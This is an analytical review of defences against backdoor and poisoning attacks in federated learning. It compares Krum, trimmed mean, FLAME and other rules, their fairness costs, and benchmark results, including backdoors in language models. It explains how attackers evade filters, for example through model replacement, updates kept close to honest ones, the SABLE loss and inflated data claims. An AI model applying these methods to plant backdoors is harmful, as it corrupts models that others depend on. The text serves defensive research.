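A limit on length applies to each update separately, but a server can also compare the updates in a round and discard or discount those that lie far from the rest. This approach comes from research on Byzantine failures, in which some participants may send anything, through a fault or on purpose. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging can't withstand even one such participant, because that participant can choose an update that produces any average it wants. They proposed a rule called Krum instead.

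### Four rules and five updates

Krum selects a single update and ignores the others. It gives update $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $n$ is the number of updates, $f$ is the number of attackers the server wants to tolerate, and the sum covers the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The update with the lowest score wins.

Suppose each update is a single number. Clients A to D are honest, though D has unusual data, and E is an attacker. With five updates and $f = 1$, each update's score is the sum of the squared distances to its two nearest updates.

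| Client | Update | Two nearest updates | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 1.30 |
| E | 5.0 | 2.0 and 1.3 | 22.69 |

Krum selects B and moves the parameter by 1.1. Plain averaging would have moved it by 2.08, mostly because of E.

Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Wang and colleagues averaged $n-f$ of them, which in this example drops only E and gives 1.35. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum because it performs better, but it had no theoretical guarantee until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) proved that it is robust.

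The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. It drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end leaves B, C and D, with an average of 1.47.

The geometric median, which *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses in a method called RFA, is the point $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \|z - w_k\|$$

where $w_k$ is the model that client $k$ returns and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. The plain average minimises the squared distances instead, so a model pulls harder the further away it is. In the geometric median, distance makes no difference to the strength of the pull. With one parameter and equal weights, the result is the ordinary median, which is 1.3 here.

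An attacker can influence the result even when the rule drops its value. If E had sent 1.0, the trimmed mean would have been 1.13. By sending 5.0, E raises it to 1.47, because the rule then keeps D's value and drops A's. Sending five million would have the same effect as sending 5.0, so the attacker's influence in each round is limited.

### What Krum's guarantee assumes

Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update Krum selects points, on average, in a direction that reduces the model's overall error. The proof assumes that honest updates come independently from the same distribution, so no honest client has unusual data. Blanchard and colleagues also list biases in the data distribution as a possible cause of a Byzantine failure. In federated learning, data normally differ between clients. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, concludes that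 distance-based rules such as Multi-Krum are unsuitable under those conditions.

The proof also requires honest updates to be close to one another. With ten updates and one attacker, the true gradient must be at least about 4.8 times as long as the typical distance between an honest update and that gradient. This condition becomes harder to meet as the model converges, because the gradient shrinks.

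Even when its conditions hold, the guarantee concerns overall error. A backdoor that targets images of Southwest planes hardly changes overall error, so an update could satisfy the theorem and still carry the backdoor.

### How the rules fared against edge-case backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA with one attacker taking part in every tenth round. They also tested the trimmed mean after a NeurIPS reviewer asked about it.

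| Rule | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Failed on CIFAR-10 and on tweets | Succeeded |
| Multi-Krum | Failed on CIFAR-10, succeeded on tweets | Succeeded |
| Geometric median (RFA) | Succeeded, but more slowly than under plain averaging | Succeeded |
| Trimmed mean (CIFAR-10 only) | Succeeded slowly | Succeeded slowly |

Data poisoning often failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because training on mislabelled rare images tends to produce a large update. In model poisoning, the attacker can keep its model close to the global one.

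Krum then makes the attack stronger, because it gives all the weight to the update it selects. As Wang and colleagues point out, the attacker gets model replacement with no extra effort. In the example, E could send 1.05, halfway between A and B. Its score would be 0.005, the lowest of the five, and Krum would select it. This would do no harm with a single parameter, but a real update has millions, and it can be close to the others in total distance while still changing the model's answer on Southwest planes.

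Under the trimmed mean with 10% trimming, backdoor accuracy took about 1,500 rounds to reach 35%, roughly three times as long as under the other rules. This is likely because Krum uses only the total distance between updates, so it can miss a few extreme parameters, whereas the trimmed mean removes extreme values of every parameter. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the result comes from one dataset.

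They argue that an attacker who controls its own training can get past any rule of this kind by training its model to resemble honest ones. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. Staying close to honest models also leaves less room for the backdoor, so even an imperfect rule can force the attacker to take part in many more rounds. Krum and the trimmed mean also reduce clients' privacy, because they need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides.

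### Why the rules may be unfair

In the earlier toy example, where no honest client had the rare input, nine updates were zero and the attacker's was +1. All four rules would return zero, so the backdoor attack would fail. But suppose the model already mislabels Southwest planes, and one honest client has correctly labelled photographs of them. Only that client's update would be nonzero, so the same rules would again return zero and the client could not correct the error.

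Any rule that fully tolerates one attacker will sometimes ignore an honest client. If nine updates agree exactly and the tenth differs, the rule must ignore the tenth because it could be malicious, even when it comes from an honest client with rare data. This tradeoff is less strict when honest updates vary, or when the clients who share the rare data outnumber the attackers the server expects.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these defences are unfair to people with rare data. Their argument has three premises:

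- Honest clients with rare data send unusual updates.
- The rules discard unusual updates.
- Without those updates, the model works worse for the people whose data are rare.

### Ten honest clients with Southwest planes

To test whether the rules reject honest clients, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Krum never selected any of the ten. If it had chosen at random from all 200 clients, it would have selected one of the ten in about 5% of rounds, or about 25 times in 500 rounds, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

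Multi-Krum occasionally accepted these clients' updates, but only when several of the clients took part in the same round. This fits the reasoning above, because clients with similar data send similar updates, which then no longer look like isolated outliers.

The test supports the first two premises, but the rarity of the images may not be the only cause of the ten clients' distance from the others. Wang and colleagues found in a separate test that clients with more data tend to send longer updates. If the ten clients received the Southwest photographs on top of their usual share, the extra data may explain some of that distance.

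### One honest client with WOW planes

A second experiment measured how rejection affected the model. Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, all of which took part in every round. They gave one honest client 588 extra photographs of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled "airplane". An attacker poisoned its training data with photographs of Southwest planes for 50 consecutive rounds.

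They measured fairness with the accuracy-parity ratio,

$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

where $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the model's accuracy on the data of the worst-served and best-served clients. A ratio of 1 means that the model is equally accurate for everyone. Krum rejected both the attacker and the client with the WOW planes. This kept backdoor accuracy low, but the model did poorly on WOW planes and the ratio was lower than without a defence. Without Krum, the ratio was higher and the backdoor succeeded.

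The experiment shows that the conflict can occur, but gives little evidence of how common or serious it is. The honest client was an extreme case. An even share of CIFAR-10 is about 556 images, so the WOW planes made up more than half of the client's data, and no other client had any.

The ratio also depends only on the best-served and worst-served clients. Suppose the model classifies 80% of everyone's CIFAR-10 images correctly and gets every WOW plane wrong. Its accuracy for the client with the WOW planes is then 39%. The ratio is 0.49, which reveals the harm to that client, while average accuracy across the clients has fallen by less than half a percentage point. But if accuracy for the best-served client then fell from 80% to 50%, the ratio would rise to 0.78 without any benefit to the client with the WOW planes.

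Krum is also an unusually harsh rule, since it uses one update per round and discards the rest. If a server picked one of 90 clients at random each round, it would have about a 57% chance of never picking a given client in 50 rounds. The model could therefore have failed to learn about WOW planes even if Krum had no bias against unusual updates. Repeating the experiment with Multi-Krum, which keeps most updates, would better measure the cost of rejecting outliers.

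### Noise and rare inputs

Defences that add noise can be unfair to unusual honest clients without rejecting them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, noise lowered accuracy on the whole test set and on ordinary CIFAR-10 planes, but lowered it most on correctly labelled Southwest planes, as Feldman's theory would predict.

*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that privacy mechanisms may harm underrepresented classes most. It also describes how privacy noise and outlier rejection can compound each other. The noise clients add may make honest updates about rare types of network attack overlap more with malicious updates, so a server that rejects outliers by taking the median of each parameter has more trouble preserving what the honest clients learned.

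### Who pays among real hospitals

Hospital data provide a broader test, with naturally occurring differences between clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compares eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each divided among four to six hospitals or regions. The table shows some of the results when there is no attacker, every hospital has equal weight, and the server is set up to handle one attacker. The first number is overall performance and the second is performance for the worst-served hospital or region. The heart and skin figures are accuracy percentages, and the breast cancer figures measure how well the model ranks patients by survival.

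| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 43.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 / 69.8 | 80.5 / 66.3 | 46.5 / 39.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 65.8 | 79.7 / 64.4 | 44.2 / 37.8 |
| Multi-Krum | too few hospitals | 81.2 / 63.8 | 48.0 / 36.8 |
| Krum | too few hospitals | 69.0 / 51.1 | 23.2 / 17.7 |

On the skin data, every rule in the table made the model worse for the worst-served hospital, as the fairness argument predicts. Krum did badly on both datasets where it was usable. But discounting an unusual client doesn't always hurt the worst-served clients. On the heart data, the trimmed mean halved the influence of the Swiss hospital, whose updates were the most distant, yet improved accuracy for the worst-served hospital by about three points.

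The clients with unusual updates weren't always small. The Swiss hospital had only 30 patients in the training data, but on the skin data the largest centre, with 53% of the images, was among the most heavily down-weighted. The smallest centre's accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median.

Weighting hospitals by how much data they have can reverse the problem. When Malkani did this in the median and the geometric median, the largest skin centre held more than half the weight, so it effectively determined the result. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74.3% to 43.1%.

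Malkani also trained models with one hospital left out, which bears on the third premise. This lowered accuracy for the excluded hospital's patients by up to 34 points on the heart data and 42 on the skin data. A hospital that a rule gives less weight, rather than excluding completely, should usually lose less. The models were mostly linear and the attacks weren't backdoors, but the results make it hard to dismiss the WOW experiment as an artefact of one odd client.

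### Rules for uneven data

Making honest updates more alike before applying a rule can reduce the conflict. Malkani describes bucketing, a method by Karimireddy and colleagues in which the server randomly groups the updates, averages each group, and applies the rule to the averages, so an unusual client stands out less. The method needs more than twice as many groups as attackers, so ten clients in pairs can tolerate up to two attackers, but four hospitals in pairs can't tolerate any. Bucketing also dilutes malicious updates in the same way as unusual honest ones, so it doesn't help the server tell them apart.

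*ProDiGy* (2025) proposes another rule for uneven data. It starts from the observation that malicious updates become harder to tell from honest ones as clients' data diverge.

To be fairer, some federations give more weight to clients for whom the model performs badly. *FUSE* (2026) points out that this makes those clients' updates longer, so a filter on length suppresses the clients the weighting is meant to help. Removing the filter is also risky, because an attacker can pose as a badly served client.

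Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, measured that risk on a collection of handwritten characters. Without an attack, ordinary training reached 80.4% accuracy and a fairness method reached 80.9%. When a fifth of the clients trained on false labels, ordinary training reached 77.3%, but the fairness method fell to 63.6%. They also tested Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and several other defences, and each either made accuracy more uneven across honest clients or failed to provide robustness. These results support Wang and colleagues' claim that robustness and fairness conflict. They come from different data and a different measure of fairness, the spread of accuracy across all honest clients.

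### Giving each client its own model

Li and colleagues argue that robustness and fairness conflict because one global model has to serve clients with different data. In their method, Ditto, the clients still train a global model $w^*$, but each client $k$ also keeps a personal model $v_k$ that minimises

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_k - w^*\|^2$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on the client's own data. If $\lambda$ is zero, the client learns only from its own data. As $\lambda$ grows, the personal model approaches the global one. A client with unusual data can therefore adapt its model even if the server ignores its updates.

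In the same test with false labels, Li and colleagues report 80.2% accuracy for Ditto, higher than either of the other methods. Across all their datasets and attacks, Ditto was on average about six points more accurate than the strongest robust alternative. Personal models can also be used alongside outlier rejection on the server. *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) describes one such method, Fed+, which can build the shared model with a geometric median.

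The attacks tested on Ditto aimed to damage the model in general, and Li and colleagues left backdoors to future work. Under the formula, protection against an edge-case backdoor would seem to depend on each client's data. In the toy example with accidental correction, the attacker raised the global score for the rare plane to +0.67, which means "truck". Suppose a client has correctly labelled photographs that pull its personal score towards −1, and its loss is half the squared distance from −1. With $\lambda = 1$, the personal score is about −0.17, so the client's model classifies the plane as "airplane", but with $\lambda = 2$ the score is +0.11 and the backdoor survives.

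Li and colleagues let clients choose smaller values of $\lambda$ when they believe a strong attack is under way. Clients have little reason to believe this when a backdoor leaves main-task accuracy intact. A client with enough photographs of the rare planes might still choose a small value because the resulting model works better on its own data.

Personalisation could protect the owner of the WOW photographs, but not someone who shows the model a Southwest plane for the first time. A client with no such photographs has no data to correct the model's score, so its personal model may keep the backdoor whatever personalisation setting the client chooses.

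## Tests of later defences against edge-case backdoors

An update can have a normal length, lie close to the others and still change the model's answers on a few rare inputs. Later defences therefore check whether clients agree on the direction of a change, sort updates into clusters, or test how each client's model behaves. Researchers often test these defences with pixel triggers, which reveals little about how well the defences handle rare natural inputs. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared many defences in one set-up and included an edge-case attack.

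### One attack against many defences

Their CIFAR-10 federation had 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. A second federation used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer, with 3,550 clients and 30 per round. In both, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients. Over 300 rounds, these clients attacked whenever the server picked them, poisoning 20 of every 64 training examples. The attacker didn't know which defence the server used, so it could not adapt the attack to that defence.

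The table gives backdoor accuracy averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The main-task accuracies come from separate runs without an attacker.

| Defence | Evidence it uses | Backdoor accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor accuracy, FEMNIST | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | – | 46.6% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Robust learning rate | Agreement in direction | 2.8% | 0% | 27.9% |
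| FoolsGold | Suspicious similarity | 14.5% | 95.0% | 10.2% |
| FLAME | Clusters of directions | 58.0% | not reported | 72.6% |
| DeepSight | Inspection of each model | 49.7% | not reported | 73.7% |
| FLDetector | Consistency over time | 41.9% | not reported | 74.1% |
| BackdoorIndicator | Planted test tasks | 24.4% | not reported | 61.3% |

Dao and colleagues report the main-task figures in an appendix on FEMNIST but don't name the dataset used. It is probably CIFAR-10, because FoolsGold's 10.2% is close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten equally common classes.

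The tables also don't show how often the model made the attacker's chosen error before the attack. The CIFAR-10 network started with a main-task accuracy of 74%, so it may already have mislabelled some of the edge cases. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for part of a backdoor accuracy of 20 or 30%.

### Agreement in direction

Robust learning rate, a defence from 2021, holds a vote on each parameter. Every client's update counts as a vote to raise the parameter or to lower it. If the votes are lopsided enough, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise it applies the opposite change:

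$$\text{step}_j = \begin{cases} +\bar\Delta_j & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \text{sign}(\Delta_{i,j})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\bar\Delta_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta_{i,j}$ is client $i$'s change to parameter $j$, $\bar\Delta_j$ is the average change, and $\theta$ is the required margin.

Suppose five honest clients raise a parameter by 0.02, four lower it by 0.02, and an attacker raises it by 0.30. The average change is +0.032, almost all of it from the attacker. The clients vote six to four to raise the parameter, a margin of two. If the server requires a margin of four, it instead lowers the parameter by 0.032, which moves the model away from the backdoor.

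This defence works better when the attacker targets inputs that no other client has, because few clients then vote with the attacker. But it also harms honest clients with rare data. If only one client had WOW planes, Krum and similar defences would ignore that client, whereas this defence would train the model to do worse on those planes. Honest clients also disagree about many parameters when their data differ, and the server then reverses useful changes. This may explain why the model reached only 27.9% main-task accuracy.

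The low backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10, which averaged 2.8% over the attack's last 30 rounds, is also misleading. Backdoor accuracy peaked at 100%, and Dao and colleagues report that it stayed above 50% for 133 rounds after the attack, so the backdoor must have appeared and disappeared. On FEMNIST the backdoor never appeared. This is the best result in the table, but its usefulness depends on how well the model still classified ordinary characters.

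FoolsGold relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that an attacker's clients resemble one another more than honest clients do, so it gives less weight to updates that point in very similar directions. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy still peaked at 92.3%, and on FEMNIST the defence had no visible benefit.

### Clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME, from 2022, compares the directions of whole updates using their cosine similarity,

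$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_k}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_k\|}$$

which is 1 for updates that point the same way, whatever their lengths. A clustering method finds the main group of similar updates, and the server discards those outside it. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length and adds noise.

On CIFAR-10, FLAME made the edge-case attack stronger, raising backdoor accuracy from 46.6% under plain averaging to 58.0%. It discarded only 7% of the malicious updates, and only 2.6% of the updates it discarded were malicious. Given the attacker's share of the clients, FLAME must have discarded more than 40% of the honest updates in rounds with an attacker. That would have raised the attacker's share of the average from about one in seven to about one in five.

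A likely reason is that most of the attacker's training examples were ordinary, correctly labelled images, so its updates would point in much the same direction as honest ones. Honest clients also had uneven mixtures of classes, which pulled their updates in different directions.

The FEMNIST tests show more directly that edge cases can be harder to detect than pixel patches. FLAME found 69.4% of the malicious updates when the attacker used a fixed patch and 7.0% when the attacker used edge cases. DeepSight, which checks each client's model for signs of a well-trained backdoor before clustering, found 93.7% with the patch and 56.7% with edge cases. The attacker poisoned the same share of each batch in both attacks, so the type of target probably explains much of the difference.

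Detecting most malicious updates may not be enough to stop a backdoor. Dao and colleagues ran Multi-Krum with the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. On CIFAR-10, it detected 83.5% of them, but about one still got through every six rounds, and backdoor accuracy was 35.4%. (This figure is from the paper's table; the text gives one below 20%.) On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum detected only 2.1% of malicious updates.

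FLDetector predicts each client's next update from that client's history and removes clients whose updates don't fit. On CIFAR-10 it detected 20% of the malicious updates, and 40% of the updates it flagged were malicious. Dao and colleagues got the same figures for all five attacks they tried, as would happen if the detector had removed five clients each time, two of them malicious. The type of backdoor seems not to have affected which clients it flagged.

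### Several distances at once

Two updates can be equally far from the average by one measure and at very different distances by another. Suppose one update differs from the average by 1 in a single parameter, and another differs by 0.001 in each of a million parameters. The straight-line distance is 1 for both, but the sum of the absolute differences is 1 for the first and 1,000 for the second.

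Multi-Metrics, which Huang and colleagues published in 2023, uses both of these distances and cosine similarity. It rescales the three measures so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger, then combines them into one score per client. The server keeps the 30% of clients with the lowest scores.

This could expose a backdoor that changes a few parameters sharply. But the defence can't use the rarity of the backdoor's inputs to detect it, because all three quantities measure how an update differs from others, not which inputs it affects. Keeping three clients out of ten also makes the server likely to discard an honest client with unusual data.

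Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, point out another weakness in Multi-Metrics, which weights the clients it keeps by the amount of data they claim to have. With 20 clients, the server keeps six. If one of those six is malicious and claims 100 times as much data as each of the others, it gets about 95% of the weight. This allows model replacement without a long update, and it would work for any target, including an edge case.

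### Sparse updates and checks by clients

In SparseFed, the server adds up the clients' updates and applies only the largest entries of the total. In the earlier example with ten clients, the unusual client moved the parameter by 0.022. If all ten clients change another parameter by 0.05, the server will keep that change and drop the first.

Rarity therefore helps the defence at first. But many sparse training methods save the dropped entries and add them to the next round's total, so an attacker that repeated its change three times would accumulate 0.066, enough to exceed a change of 0.05. Discarding the dropped entries would remove the backdoor, but also what the model learns from honest clients' rare data.

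BaFFLe relies on clients' data instead of their updates. After a round, clients test the new global model on their own examples and report whether it has become suspiciously worse. This works well only if honest clients hold the inputs that the attacker targets, and they rarely hold edge-case inputs.

In the earlier federation of 1,000 clients, 100 held one photograph each of someone in Cretan costume. If ten random clients check each new model, at least six will hold such a photograph in only about one round in 7,000, so a majority vote would almost never catch the error. Even for a client with the photograph, the error rate on 500 images would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. The server could reject a model after a single complaint, but then one dishonest client could block training indefinitely.

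BackFed's results don't cover SparseFed, BaFFLe or Multi-Metrics, so these arguments about rarity are based on how the methods work, not on BackFed's edge-case tests.

### Planted tasks that reveal other backdoors

BackdoorIndicator (2024) uses the rarity of backdoor inputs to detect attacks. Before sending out the global model, the server trains it to give chosen labels to some images that don't belong to the main task. Honest training should gradually erase what the model learned about these images. Training on a backdoor may help preserve it, because a backdoor also teaches the model to attach a fixed label to inputs outside the ordinary data. The server tests each returned model on the images and rejects any model that still gives the chosen labels to too many of them.

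Edge cases should be relatively easy for this method to find, since they lie far from most of the data. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.2% of the malicious updates in the edge-case attack, compared with 66.6% in an attack using a fixed patch. But only 13.6% of the updates it flagged were malicious, which is close to the attacker's share of all updates in those rounds. BackFed reports a false alarm rate of 99.1% in rounds without an attacker.

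The detector caught the attacker by flagging almost every client. With ten clients per round, its false alarm rate of 99.1% leaves about one accepted update every eleven rounds. The model could have changed very little with so few updates, and the backdoor accuracy of 24.4% may mostly reflect errors it made before the attack. The high false alarm rate may also come from a problem with the settings or the implementation, so it is weak evidence against the idea behind the detector.

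On FEMNIST the detector was more selective, but it caught only 32.4% of the malicious updates from the edge-case attack and 42.7% of those from the patch attack.

### Which defences work with secure aggregation

FLAME, DeepSight, Multi-Metrics, FLDetector and BackdoorIndicator need access to individual updates or models, so a server can't use these defences with ordinary secure aggregation. BackFed assumes a server with full access to the updates.

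Robust learning rate is a borderline case. It needs only the total of the updates and the total of their signs, so clients could mask their updates and signs before sending them. But a dishonest client could send signs that don't match its update, so the system would also need cryptographic proofs like those in RoFL. The central steps of SparseFed and BaFFLe don't require individual updates, because SparseFed can select the largest entries from a total and BaFFLe tests the combined model.

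Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed 14 federated learning platforms. Of the nine from industry, four offered secure aggregation and three others offered homomorphic encryption, which can also hide updates by letting a server compute on encrypted numbers. Eleven of the 14 platforms listed no defence against poisoning, and the other three listed Krum or related rules.

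### Combining a filter with fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues try to explain why single defences keep failing. They describe a backdoor by how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones on average:

$$\delta = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{average honest update}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{average malicious update}]\,\big\|$$

They argue that filters and limits work when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates stand out. They expect the second type of defence, which removes backdoors afterwards by training the model further on clean data, to work when $\delta$ is small, because the backdoor is then only weakly embedded in the weights. If a filter stops everything above $\delta_1$ and further training removes everything below $\delta_2$, an attacker can succeed only when $\delta$ is between the two, and cannot succeed at all if $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$.

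The tests used 20 clients on CIFAR-10 and an unusually powerful attacker. The attacker knew the defence and all its settings, and saw every honest update before sending its own. For some filters, the attacker mixed the malicious update with the honest average until the filter accepted the result. For others, it trained directly against the filter's score.

The server then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data. In the table, "broken" means that the attack succeeded despite the defence. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as successful if backdoor accuracy is below 50%.

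| Filter or limit | Attackers needed to break it alone | Attackers needed after adding fine-tuning | Backdoor accuracy with fine-tuning | Main-task accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

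Fine-tuning alone failed against one attacker, so the first three combinations improve on their component defences. They also worked when the clients' data differed and on MNIST. However, they lowered main-task accuracy by between five and ten percentage points from the 84.6% that an undefended model reached under attack by eight clients. With Multi-Metrics, the backdoor still worked on more than a third of its target inputs. Fenaux and colleagues nevertheless call the combinations "undefeated" and describe the loss of accuracy as minimal.

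Part of the theory also fits the experiments poorly. According to the theory, every filter or limit stops a backdoor once $\delta$ is large enough. Yet malicious updates far longer than honest ones defeated median of means, a rule that averages updates in random groups and takes the median of those averages. A rule that only limits an update's influence still leaves it some influence, whereas the three successful combinations all discard whole updates.

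### Would fine-tuning remove an edge-case backdoor?

None of these tests used edge-case inputs, whose rarity could make fine-tuning, the second half of the combination, less effective. An edge-case attacker can keep $\delta$ small by training mostly on ordinary data. The filter will then often let the attacker's updates through, as FLAME did in BackFed, leaving only fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

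Fine-tuning can correct an error directly only if the clean data contain the relevant inputs. If one photograph in 5,000 shows a Cretan costume, a random set of 2,000 photographs has a 67% chance of containing none. Fine-tuning could then remove the false label only as a side effect of training on other photographs.

The theory does not account for this because it measures a backdoor only by how much it changes the weights. Fenaux and colleagues reason that a small $\delta$ leaves the fine-tuned model close to one trained on clean data. But two models with similar weights can still disagree on a few inputs, as Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows. The threshold $\delta_2$ therefore ought to depend on the target as well, and could be much lower for photographs of Southwest planes than for a patch that appears on many kinds of ordinary image.

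BackFed offers indirect evidence on how well fine-tuning removes edge-case backdoors. On FEMNIST, the edge-case backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 198 rounds of further training after the attack ended, compared with 48 rounds for a fixed-patch backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues' fine-tuning is more aggressive than this further training because it briefly uses a high learning rate, so it might work better.

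On CIFAR-10, the patch backdoor appeared to last longer, with a lifespan of 263 rounds against zero for the edge-case backdoor, but the edge-case backdoor averaged only 46.6% at the end of the attack, so it was unlikely to meet the 50% threshold for counting as alive. Dao and colleagues' claim that edge-case backdoors generally last longer holds on FEMNIST under plain averaging, clipping, the median and Krum, but not under every rule they tested.

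A server operator who suspects a particular target could add correctly labelled examples of it to the clean set. This would probably help a great deal, but the operator would have to guess the target and already have clean data.

### Natural attributes instead of patches

*Beyond Corner Patches* describes an attack called SABLE, which uses a visible but natural-looking attribute as its trigger. In one task, the model recognised hair colour in celebrity photographs. The attacker used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to some faces and labelled them all "black hair". In the other task, the attacker added a small blue cap above stop signs and labelled them as a different traffic sign. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight trained in every round.

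The malicious clients minimised a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda_1 \max\big(0,\; m - \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|^2\big) + \lambda_2\, \text{mean}_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{g})^2$$

The first part trains the network to give clean images their correct labels and edited images the attacker's label. The second part pushes $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ at least a margin $m$ apart, where $\phi$ is the output of the network's next-to-last layer, and $x$ and $x'$ are the same photograph before and after editing. This trains the network to react to the sunglasses and not to the face. The third part keeps the client's parameters $\theta_j$ close to the global ones, $\theta_j^g$. The attack also avoids changing the parameters that matter most for clean images.

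The table compares SABLE with a simpler attack that trains on edited and clean images without the extra terms. The hair-colour figures are for a ResNet-18 network. Accuracy without an attack comes from training with only the six honest clients.

| Rule | Hair colour, backdoor accuracy: simple / SABLE | Hair colour, main-task accuracy: no attack / SABLE | Stop signs, backdoor accuracy: simple / SABLE | Stop signs, main-task accuracy: no attack / SABLE |
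|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2% / 81.3% | 86.0% / 84.5% | 96.6% / 100% | 96.8% / 97.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% / 86.5% | 85.5% / 85.1% | 97.8% / 99.4% | 96.1% / 96.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% / 84.5% | 87.5% / 79.5% | 63.4% / 98.4% | 96.3% / 92.5% |
| FLAME | 59.3% / 59.8% | 85.7% / 83.7% | 98.8% / 99.4% | 94.0% / 96.7% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% / 87.8% | 85.9% / 82.6% | 89.8% / 90.0% | 78.9% / 72.9% |

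FilterFL (2025) tries to extract what each update adds to the model and exclude the parts that belong to a backdoor. It did little against SABLE in either task. FLAME limited the hair-colour backdoor to about 60% but had almost no effect on the stop-sign backdoor.

SABLE's extra terms made the largest difference under Multi-Krum, where they raised backdoor accuracy by more than 30 points in both tasks. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that an attacker who controls its own training can get past a distance-based rule by keeping its model close to honest ones. However, main-task accuracy under Multi-Krum was eight points lower than without an attack for hair colour and nearly four points lower for traffic signs, which an operator might notice.

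The results are less informative about natural inputs than the attack's description suggests. The paper argues that tests with synthetic patches underestimate the danger, but both attacks it compares use natural-looking triggers. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of SABLE's training method, but does not test whether sunglasses are harder to defend against than a patch. The test images also came from the same editing process as the training images, so a model could have learned to recognise traces of the editing. The paper leaves fully physical tests to future work.

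SABLE also differs from an edge-case attack. Its trigger can go on many faces, and sunglasses are not particularly rare, so honest clients may well have correctly labelled photographs of people wearing them. The attacker compensated by controlling a quarter of the clients and taking part in every round. In a separate test with ten clients, backdoor accuracy rose with the number of malicious clients under all three rules tested, reaching 100% with four.

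### Random selection and more kinds of data

Chen and colleagues argue that attack research exaggerates the danger by letting malicious clients take part on a fixed schedule. They tested six backdoor attacks, including an edge-case attack, on images, text and tabular data. The federation had 100 clients, 1 to 10% of them malicious, and the server picked ten at random in each round. Clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. The server used plain averaging without a defence.

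Under these conditions, several attacks became weaker or less stable. The edge-case attack did better than most on Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, where it stayed effective at every share of attackers tested and reduced main-task accuracy only slightly. Model replacement and two other attacks did much worse there. On images and text, several of the six attacks still worked well.

One of the paper's arguments about random client selection is too strong for edge-case backdoors. Chen and colleagues calculate that a client with a 10% chance of selection has only a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five consecutive rounds. But a lasting backdoor doesn't require consecutive rounds, or the same client each time. With ten malicious clients out of 100, at least one takes part in about 67% of rounds. Even a single malicious client takes part in a tenth of rounds on average, as often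 as the attacker did in most of the 2020 experiments.

Chen and colleagues also recommend averaging backdoor accuracy over the last tenth of training and reporting how much it varies. The variation matters because a low average can hide a high peak, as in the robust learning rate result on CIFAR-10.

### Language models

Rare phrases are the natural edge cases for language models, and an attacker can find an almost unlimited number of them. Dao and colleagues tested two small models with 10% of the clients malicious. The first was an LSTM that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. The attacker trained it to learn the 2018 backdoor "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious". The second was ALBERT, a compact transformer that classified tweets. A fixed sentence at the start of a tweet triggered its backdoor.

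With model replacement, backdoor accuracy stayed above 95% in both models, including for 200 rounds after the attack. The Reddit phrase resembles the edge-case openings about Athens, but the attacker added it to the end of other people's text, like a trigger. The results show that such phrases can persist, but not which defence would remove them, because the server used none.

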